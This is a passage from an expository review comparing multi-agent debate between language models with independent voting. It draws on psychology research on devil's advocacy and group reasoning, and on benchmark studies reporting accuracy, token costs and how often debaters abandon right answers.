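0.25 × 27.5 ≈ 6.9 facts for the weaker side and 0.75 × 17.0 ≈ 12.8 for the stronger

The weaker side would then supply 35% of what the judge heard, although only 25% of the facts supported it. This extra share corrects a judge who already favours the stronger side too much, but it misleads one who had weighed the two sides correctly.

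Arguing a side can also change what the arguer believes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology behind adversarial procedure, argues that lawyers who take on a partisan role come to interpret the evidence in line with it. The effect can spread to witnesses. In two simulated trials, students who had watched a film of a fight gave testimony that favoured the client of the partisan lawyer who had interviewed them. A debater assigned a side may therefore come to believe it and become a less reliable source for the judge.

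### Considering the opposite without an opponent

People can look for reasons against their own views without an opponent. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, prompting people to think of those possibilities should reduce bias more than telling them to be unbiased.

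One of their experiments revisited the biased reading of death-penalty studies that Lord, Ross and Lepper had found in 1979. The researchers told some participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way. The second experiment looked at the one-sided questions people ask when they test an impression of someone's personality. Besides giving direct instructions, the researchers used materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

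In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair. This is probably because people who are told to be fair believe they already are, so the instruction gives them nothing different to do. Asking how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make, which can expose a double standard.

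The method also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. But it doesn't always work. In another experiment, mock jurors who had to play devil's advocate with each piece of evidence were still swayed by their early leaning towards guilt or innocence. This may be because people can raise objections without taking them seriously.

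### Critics and rival plans in group decisions

Management researchers have compared two ways of building disagreement into a group. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup proposes a plan and another criticises it, without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before agreeing on a decision. Researchers usually compare both methods with consensus, in which members discuss the problem freely until they agree.

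In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan ran the best-known comparison of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Groups using either of the first two methods, which build in conflict, produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision.

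Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, then compared each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups using either kind of conflict did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This is a low standard, because a group can meet it just by adopting its best member's plan. Since the consensus groups didn't meet it, free discussion evidently wasted some of what their members knew.

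Other studies differ on which form of conflict is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro tested 25 groups on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups took longer to write their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended (1991)*, which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry did best on long-term planning. The participants who used it were also the most satisfied, contrary to earlier studies.

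Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by pooling the experiments, first in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) and again in 1990. The 1990 analysis favoured devil's advocacy over following an expert's unchallenged recommendation, which shows the value of having a critic but not that the critic needs a rival plan.

These results apply only partly to debate between models. Business plans have no answer key, so "better" means that raters scored them higher. A plan that has survived criticism may cover more considerations and seem more thorough, whether or not it would succeed. The extra time that Stone and colleagues observed may also explain some of the improvement, since a consensus group given the same time might have improved too.

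### Sincere and assigned dissent

In most of these studies, someone disagrees because the procedure requires it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether an assigned critic has the same effect as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low amount and learned that two others did as well. A third person, B, argued for a high amount, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written B's arguments in advance and used the same ones in both conditions.

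Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, and did less of the broader thinking that a sincere dissenter is supposed to prompt. The arguments were the same, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about B.

They might have assumed that B didn't mean it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by varying what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know. This time, the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions the groups found. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one who believed the assigned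 position, so the role itself seems to have weakened the arguments.

Listeners have a sound reason to treat the two differently. A sincere dissenter has looked at the same facts and reached another conclusion, which is itself evidence. Suppose a first answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the reviewer objects, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 30% to

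(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

An assigned opponent objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the objection itself, and the chance stays at 30% until the judge examines the argument. Likewise, when debaters are told which side to take, a judge who can't evaluate their arguments learns nothing from their disagreement. If two models reached different answers independently, their disagreement would at least show that the question was open.

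Nemeth's participants seem to have become more attached to their first view, and discounting an objection because someone had to make it doesn't justify that. In a debate between opposing sides, a judge might dismiss a sound objection for the same reason. But in the 1972 trial experiment, the same suspicion of partisans may have protected the judges from a long run of one-sided facts.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested whether real disagreement and devil's advocacy reduce confirmation bias, which they measured by how far groups sought information that supported their preferred choice. The 201 participants, who were employees and managers from companies and public organisations, worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.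 Real disagreement prevented the bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect, presumably because a group that feels sure of its choice has little reason to look for problems.

### Solving the selection task in groups

The largest gains from discussion occur on a logic puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966, separate from his earlier task with number triples. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

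David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to college students in 1998. Only 9% of those working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups, which had five or six members each. A group might succeed simply because one member knows the answer and convinces the rest. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is

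1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

In a group of six, the chance that at least one member would find the answer alone is 43%. The groups did much better than that, so many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. A majority vote among five independent people, the human counterpart of self-consistency, would be right less than 1% of the time.

Later studies found smaller but still large gains for groups. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported in 2007 that individuals scored 9% and groups scored 50%. In a 2016 study by Mercier and colleagues, whose theory of reasoning predicts that groups would do better, individuals scored 20% and groups scored 63%.

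Discussion works so well here because anyone can check the solution once they hear it. Psychologists call such problems intellective, meaning that they have a demonstrably correct answer. A member who has chosen E and 4 can check the case for 7 by imagining a vowel on the other side, without having to trust the person who proposed it. One person with the right reason can therefore persuade a majority. No single observation can settle a question of strategy or fair compensation, so a majority can reasonably remain unconvinced.

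These experiments are weaker evidence for opposing-side debate than they appear from the numbers. Moshman and Geil did not assign positions, and group members could change their minds at any time, so their groups were more like peer debate. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu also replaced discussion with competitive auctions between participants with conflicting financial interests. People learned as much about the task from the auctions as from ordinary group work. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to participants getting feedback on their earnings and pooling information, neither of which requires two people to defend opposite answers.

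### When opposition helped

Having an opposing side helped people most when something already favored one side of the decision. In the 1972 trials, a second presenter made no detectable difference to judges who had no prior expectation, and partisan investigators worked harder than neutral ones only when the facts they found went against their own side. If people would have judged a question fairly anyway, adding an opponent is more likely to give the weaker side undue weight.

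The listener must also be able to use the objection. On the selection task this takes one step of logic, but a juror with a complicated case has to interpret each piece of evidence, so an early leaning can influence the result. When nobody could demonstrate the answer, real disagreement worked better than assigned disagreement in experiments by Nemeth and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Assigned criticism still helped management groups that would otherwise have agreed too easily.

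Even then, the outcome depends on how people argue. In a later review of collaborative reasoning, Moshman notes that groups can also be less rational than their members. He finds that argument works best among people who respect one another and are willing to be persuaded by reasons, conditions that a contest between two sides can easily undermine.

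## Does debate beat independent attempts at the same cost?

Extra attempts can raise accuracy even without any arguing, so measuring what the arguing adds requires comparing debate with self-consistency on a matched budget. The result depends on how researchers count that budget. Suppose three copies of a model debate a 100-token question for three rounds, writing nine answers of 300 tokens each. Nine independent attempts would read 900 tokens and write 2,700, for a total of 3,600. The debaters also write 2,700, but in the second and third rounds each one reads the question and all three answers from the previous round, or 1,000 tokens per round. They read 6,300 tokens in all, for a total of 9,000. The two methods use the same number of calls and write the same number of tokens, but debate processes 2.5 times as many tokens overall.

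### A vote before the debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. Five copies of a model answered each question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. For comparison, the researchers also took a vote on the five original answers. They used seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense, the most likely continuation of a passage, and which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

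| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Best version of debate | 73.77% | 69.90% |
| Vote without debate | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The comparison favoured debate, which had the larger budget. A debate with two rounds of revision takes 15 calls, while the vote took five. The table also shows only the best of nine versions of debate, which differed in the number of rounds and in which debaters read each other's answers.

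Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic set, which has only 100 problems. The vote got 99% of them right and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without the arithmetic set. So voting did about as well as debate or better, using a third of the calls.

Tests on other models gave similar results. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the best debate scored within a percentage point of each other on all four sets of questions. When Choi and colleagues gave each agent a different profession, such as doctor or psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

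Whether debate beats the vote can depend on how researchers extract the answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with an extraction method from an earlier debate study. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method missed many correct answers, so some of the gains in early debate studies may have come from grading errors.

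### Why an exchange of answers may change nothing

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its value now. Debate therefore doesn't bring an agent any closer to the right answer on average. The same property is desirable in a single model, where He and colleagues used it to test whether the model handles evidence properly.

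In the model, an agent's belief consists of a positive number for each possible answer, α₁ to α_K, with α₁ for the right one. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. If S is their sum, the agent gives the right answer with probability

p = α₁ / S

The agent then reads n answers from its peers and adds 1 to the matching number for each answer it sees. If c of the answers are right, its new belief is

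p′ = (α₁ + c) / (S + n)

The peers are copies with the same belief, so each is right with probability p, and the expected value of c is np. Since α₁ = pS, the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Suppose there are two possible answers and the agent's numbers are (2, 3), so its belief in the right one is 2/5, or 0.4. It reads one answer from a like-minded peer. With probability 0.4 the peer is right, the numbers become (3, 3), and the belief rises to 0.5. With probability 0.6 the peer is wrong, the numbers become (2, 4), and the belief falls to 0.333. The average is

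0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.4

The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. That holds if all the agents are identical and read everyone's answers, but it can fail if they read only some of the answers or come from different models.

The main objection is that this model counts the peers' answers and ignores their reasons, which are what a debate is supposed to supply. Suppose the agent in the example can sometimes see that an argument is poor, and so adds only 0.5 for a wrong answer. Its belief then falls to 2/5.5, or 0.364, when the peer is wrong, and the average becomes

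0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.364 ≈ 0.418

Debate helps if agents have even a modest ability to recognise bad arguments. The theorem therefore describes agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and only experiments can show whether real models share this limitation.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. That was true for most of the question sets, but on formal logic, debate lowered the Qwen agents' accuracy from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, although the theorem predicts no change. Agents conforming to their peers could produce this decline.

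The researchers also changed the rules so that any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Qwen's average accuracy then rose to as much as 83.6%, well above the vote. This rule requires the answer key, so the result only shows how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. When the researchers used the majority's answer in place of the key, debate's accuracy rose to about 76%, still slightly below a plain vote.

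### What a vote cannot fix

Voting has a serious weakness of its own. Suppose a question has two options and each of five independent chains is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose each chain is independently right with probability p. If p is 0.6, the majority of five chains is right with probability 0.683, and with nine chains this rises to 0.733. If p is 0.4, the figures are 0.317 and 0.267. Voting reduces random error but amplifies systematic error, so adding chains makes the result worse whenever the model leans towards the wrong answer.

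Confirmation bias does the most damage when every chain starts with the same preference for a wrong option. This happens when a model strongly favours that option before it reasons, as Mistral-7B sometimes did in the tests by Wan and colleagues. A vote across the chains can then make the biased answer look well supported.

Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a vote succeeds, but the proof assumes that the right answer is already the most likely one. The bound also requires many agents when the margin is small. With two options at 60% and 40%, it applies only with more than 50 agents. In their experiments, voting raised average accuracy because the right answer was already the most common one on enough of the questions.

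An exchange of answers without reasons would not remove a shared lean either. Take five agents with the numbers (3, 2), so that each is right with probability 0.6. If they vote at once, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each first reads all five answers, including its own, and updates as in the model, they all end up with the same new belief. When most of the first answers are wrong, that belief moves towards the wrong answer. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, the majority in a vote after the exchange is right 66.7% of the time. If each agent instead starts with a 0.4 probability of being right, the exchange raises the majority's accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.3%. Debaters can correct a lean towards the wrong answer only by giving reasons that move one another towards the right one.

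### Nine answers, with and without an exchange

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) also tested peer debate, and they matched the number of answers exactly. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions from each of four sets. They chose mostly small models because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on these questions, which leaves debate little to improve.

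| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three sets where the models had room to improve. Compared with a vote among nine independent answers, it made no detectable difference on arithmetic, GSM8K or MMLU, and it scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Reading other answers might have been expected to help on CommonsenseQA, because Wan and colleagues found that strong beliefs shaped a model's reasoning on that set. The debates took 1.6 times as long as the votes and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, and nearly all the extra tokens came from rereading earlier answers.

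The exchange itself improved accuracy slightly. In ten teams that each combined different models, a vote over the first answers was right 84.6% of the time. This rose to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds, up to the fifth, brought no further gain. Across all the debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%.

Agents that copied the majority would also make more good changes than bad ones, as long as the majority was usually right. But copying can't correct a wrong majority, and the debaters sometimes did. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. A vote over the same answers could not have done this. The control still did as well overall because it used the remaining calls for new attempts.

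Ferreira and colleagues then ran 80 teams of three different models and compared each with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate matched or trailed voting in most of these comparisons. It did significantly better only on MMLU, by 2.8 points, in teams of four models with the weakest one included twice. After so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

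They also had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists. Of the claims that judges could check against a reference article, 55.6% were right after debate, compared with 64.6% in a pool of nine independent biographies. But only 54.6% were right in a biography written alone, and nine such biographies should contain about the same share of errors on average. The way the researchers pooled the claims therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, which weakens this evidence against debate.

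Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. Some models wrote so much that the transcript filled their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, and left no room for an answer. The scoring counted each missing answer as an error. With these errors included, debate scored 1.84 points below voting in one comparison. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

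### Which answers a debate changes

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) set the same limit of 960 written tokens for every method, instead of matching the number of answers. A model could write one answer, write three shorter ones and vote, or hold a debate in seven calls. In the debate, two copies of the model spoke three times each. Neither copy was assigned an answer, so this was peer debate, though it ended with a moderator's verdict instead of a vote.

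| Model and questions | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate ranked first only with Llama on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. Even there, the median debate was 518 tokens long, while the median set of three answers was only 26, since a short answer was usually enough.

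The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer, which may be too few for some of the problems. Ministral's vote did much worse than its single answer, probably because the sampling was too random for that model's arithmetic.

Hu and colleagues also grouped the 300 MuSiQue questions Llama answered by whether its three independent answers agreed. From their figures, we can calculate how often the debate corrected a wrong vote and how often it overturned a right one.

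| Three independent answers | Questions | Wrong votes corrected by debate | Right votes overturned by debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All agree | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All differ | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Voting can't correct unanimous wrong answers, because the model makes the same mistake each time. Debate corrected 28% of them, but it also overturned 27% of the unanimous right answers. A method that changed answers whether or not they were right would produce about the same result. Here debate made the model more likely to change its usual answer, but no better at detecting when that answer was wrong.

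Some of these changes would have happened without any argument, because the debaters wrote new first answers instead of starting from the three in the vote, and answers vary by chance from one set of attempts to another.

All of debate's advantage came from the 74 questions on which all three answers differed. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, because debate turned a right answer into a wrong one on only 2 of these questions, but there were only 12 right answers that it could have made wrong. Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers in every group, and it gained most where nearly all the answers were already wrong.

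Of the 47 helpful debates, 17 (36%) were on questions where the vote was unanimous and wrong. Their abstract puts this share at 66%, which makes debate look like a better remedy for shared errors, but that figure also includes questions on which only two of the three answers agreed.

### A peer debate that beat voting

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that peer debate outperformed a vote over ten independent answers when both used the same number of model calls. GPT-4o had to infer features of 1,610 products, such as the shape of a piece of jewellery, from a picture and a title. In the debate, two copies of the model chose from a list of options, gave their reasons, and read each other's responses over five rounds.

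| Method | Calls | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 1 | 85.68% |
| Vote | 10 | 86.69% |
| Debate | 10 | 87.91% |

The debate score is probably too high. In a separate table, Huang and Caragea report 86.83% for the same two agents and five rounds, which is about two products ahead of the vote. The higher score matches the result of picking the best round for each product category, which requires knowing the right answers.

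Shorter debates compare better with the vote. Two agents debating for two rounds scored 87.42%, beating the vote by 0.7 points with only four calls, fewer than half as many as the vote used. Five agents debating for the same two rounds also used ten calls, but scored 86.15%, below the vote.

Voting scored only one point higher than a single answer, which suggests that GPT-4o tended to make the same mistakes each time. Sharing reasons could help in such cases. For instance, one copy might notice a measurement in the title, and the other could check it against the picture. Huang and Caragea suggest that this kind of checking explains the gain, but they did not test it separately.

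### When the sides are assigned

All the comparisons so far test peer debate, in which the debaters can agree from the start. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested both peer debate and opposing-side debate with openPangu-Embedded-7B, a small open model. In the opposing-side debate, an affirmative debater defended the model's initial answer, a negative debater had to disagree and propose another, and a judge decided. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single answer, with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

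| Questions | Single answer | Peer debate | Opposing-side debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 61.71% | +0.38 | −13.34 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.86% | +3.41 | −4.35 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.15% | +1.22 | −5.49 |

Li and colleagues did not compare opposing-side debate with a vote over independent answers. They did compare it with a single answer, which is easier to beat, and debate did worse while using more computation. On ARC-Challenge, it used more tokens on average than any other method they tried.

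When the model starts at 87% accuracy, an opponent that must always disagree will attack more right answers than wrong ones. That may explain the loss on ARC-Challenge, but it doesn't explain why the largest loss came on GSM-Hard, where the model started with many more errors. The judge may have had trouble checking calculations with large numbers, leaving it little basis for choosing between the two sides.

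Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found the opposite with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used a similar procedure, with an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge, but the negative debater could agree if it found nothing wrong, so this was a loose form of opposing-side debate. They compared it with a vote over five chains of thought on three sets of text questions and three sets of image questions.

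| Questions | One chain | Vote of five | Debate | Tokens, vote | Tokens, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 3,482 | 4,034 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 3,772 | 3,348 |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 3,622 | 3,446 |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 11,031 | 7,803 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 14,013 | 8,796 |
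| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 9,833 | 6,777 |

Debate scored higher on all six sets, by 0.6 to 4.6 points, and used fewer tokens on five. It also distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than Llama's debates did on MuSiQue. On MedQA, it corrected 51% of the wrong answers from a single chain and overturned only 9% of the right ones.

The vote may have been a weak baseline, however. Fan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 by default. If they used that setting for the vote, the five chains would have been nearly identical, and voting would have added little. The results on two of the six sets fit this explanation, since voting improved on a single chain by at most 0.2 points.

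The GSM8K scores are another reason to doubt debate's advantage. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 71.3% with one chain, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B averaged 87.1% in tests by Choi and colleagues. The questions were not exactly the same, but something in the set-up, such as the limit of 512 tokens per response, probably held the single chains back. If so, debate gained partly by letting the model write more.

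The two studies differ in model, questions and rules, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Fan and colleagues let the negative debater accept a right answer, which removes one source of harm. Gemini may also be a better judge than a 7B model. Repeating Fan and colleagues' test with properly varied samples would show whether debate's advantage over voting is real.

### Debating only some of the questions

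Debate overturns right answers as well as wrong ones, so it might do better if a model used it only where it was likely to help. Fan and colleagues built a system in which the model answers once and criticises its own answer, and a small classifier then uses signs of hesitation in the text to decide whether to hold a debate. They trained the classifier on two question sets that they did not use in the tests.

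On MedQA, this system matched the 82.0% accuracy of debating every question and cut average token use from 4,034 to 1,300. On GSM8K, it scored 84.8%, compared with 76.4% for full debate. Most of that improvement came from skipping debates that would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which it did on 11.3% of the questions.

Hu and colleagues tried a simpler rule that takes three independent answers and holds a debate only if all three differ. On MuSiQue, the rule beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. The rule also never sends a unanimous answer to debate, so it can't correct the mistakes a model makes most consistently.

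## Why do debating models often leave an error standing?

A debate can fail to correct an error because a debater with the right answer abandons it when the others disagree, or because a debater with the wrong answer keeps it whatever the others say. The first failure happens mostly in peer debate. Debaters change their answers much less when they reply to one opponent at a time with their own earlier statements in view, and a debater with an assigned side has no reason to change its answer at all. Small models without long reasoning change their answers far more often than reasoning models do.

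### Right answers abandoned

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer each question, revise their answers twice and then vote. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasons before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy read nine pieces of reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changes the result. The questions came from GSM-Hard and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult academic subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

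The table's last two columns show the share of right answers that debaters abandoned in the final round and the share of wrong answers they corrected.

| Questions and model | Debate | Self-correction | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
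| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens, though Llama's score differences were not statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, a single answer from Qwen was right only 25.6% of the time, so the large gain under debate came from the extra attempts.

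Qwen repaired wrong answers on MMLU-Hard at a higher rate than it abandoned right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore blame the final vote for debate's poor result. But the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. If p is the share of answers that are right, v the rate of abandonment and r the rate of repair, the share stays the same when

p × v = (1 − p) × r, so p = r / (r + v)

For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the formula predicts 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or 59%, close to the 59.9% of individual answers that were right after the debate. Qwen's single answers were already right 57.3% of the time, so the predicted gain was only about two points. A model that started above 59% with the same two rates would have lost accuracy.

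Debating models would have abandoned some of their right answers even without peers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen abandoned 6.9% of its right answers during debate and 6.2% during self-correction.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is a different problem. Its copies were not simply copying the majority, since they agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. Self-correction produced the right answer in 100 cases where debate did not, and in 56 of these most of the copies had started with the right answer. Ministral also scored only 31.3% when it read unrelated reasoning, so more than half of its loss compared with self-correction appeared even when the added text contained no rival answers.

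In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether an answer was correct. When they disagreed at first, the copy that was right switched to the others' verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and debate did help it. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, debate raised accuracy from 85% for a single answer to 90%, using 14.6 times as many tokens. A vote over ten independent answers scored 86% and self-correction 87%, so debate beat the better of these by only three questions. The model changed few answers, but it corrected more than it made wrong. In the first exchange, 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, slightly below the independent vote's 73.0%.

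### Agreement after debate

Debate can lead models to agree on the same wrong answer, and their agreement may then look like confirmation. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model that debated for three rounds with three copies that reconsidered their answers alone for as many rounds. The models used were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than with solitary reflection.

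For Qwen and Gemma, the debaters' final majority answer was still 1.2 points more accurate than a vote over the three first answers, but there was no clear gain for Llama. Batra and colleagues describe this comparison as matched for computation, but the debaters wrote four times as many answers as the vote used.

They also estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong on the same questions, the number is

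n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three copies count as three voters if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. Such correlation isn't harmful in itself, because copies would also be right or wrong together if they all moved to the right answer whenever one of them found it. But it does mean that a unanimous verdict after a long debate is hardly stronger evidence than one copy's answer.

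When copies of the model began a debate split two-to-one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Debaters often switched answers before they had written any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues took responses in which a debater changed its answer, cut them off right after the debater had read the other debaters' responses, and forced an answer. In 48.5% to 65.4% of these cases, depending on the model, the forced answer was already the new one. When models changed their answers while reflecting alone, the range was only 12.6% to 35.4%. Much of what a debater writes after switching may therefore justify a choice it has already made, as in a single chain that commits to an answer early.

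An early switch can still be a sensible response to a good argument. When Qwen saw only its peers' reasoning, without their final answers, its preference moved more than twice as far as when it saw only the answers. This is evidence against the martingale result's assumption that debaters only count one another's answers. But reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, so the test can't fully separate the two.

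Another of their tests comes closer to confirmation bias. They swapped the labels on two responses, leaving the text unchanged, so that a peer's response appeared as the debater's own earlier one. This multiplied the odds that the debater would choose the peer's answer by about two to four. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar preference when they showed a model its own earlier answer.

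### Debaters that do not move

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that newer models yielded much less. Groups of two or three debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Others combined three OpenAI models, or combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two open models from other developers. Before each reply, Qian told the debater to seek common ground or to stress-test the other's position, or gave no instruction about tone.

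Tone strongly affected what the debaters said. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without these labels mostly gave the same ratings. But Qian found that each debater's first and last choices matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

The questions have no right answers, so this is evidence of persistence, not error. The debaters also often had little to settle, since they strongly agreed with each other in 64.7% to 92.4% of replies even without an instruction about tone. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, and Inkling responded sensibly by accepting the criticism, rewriting its reasons and keeping its answer.

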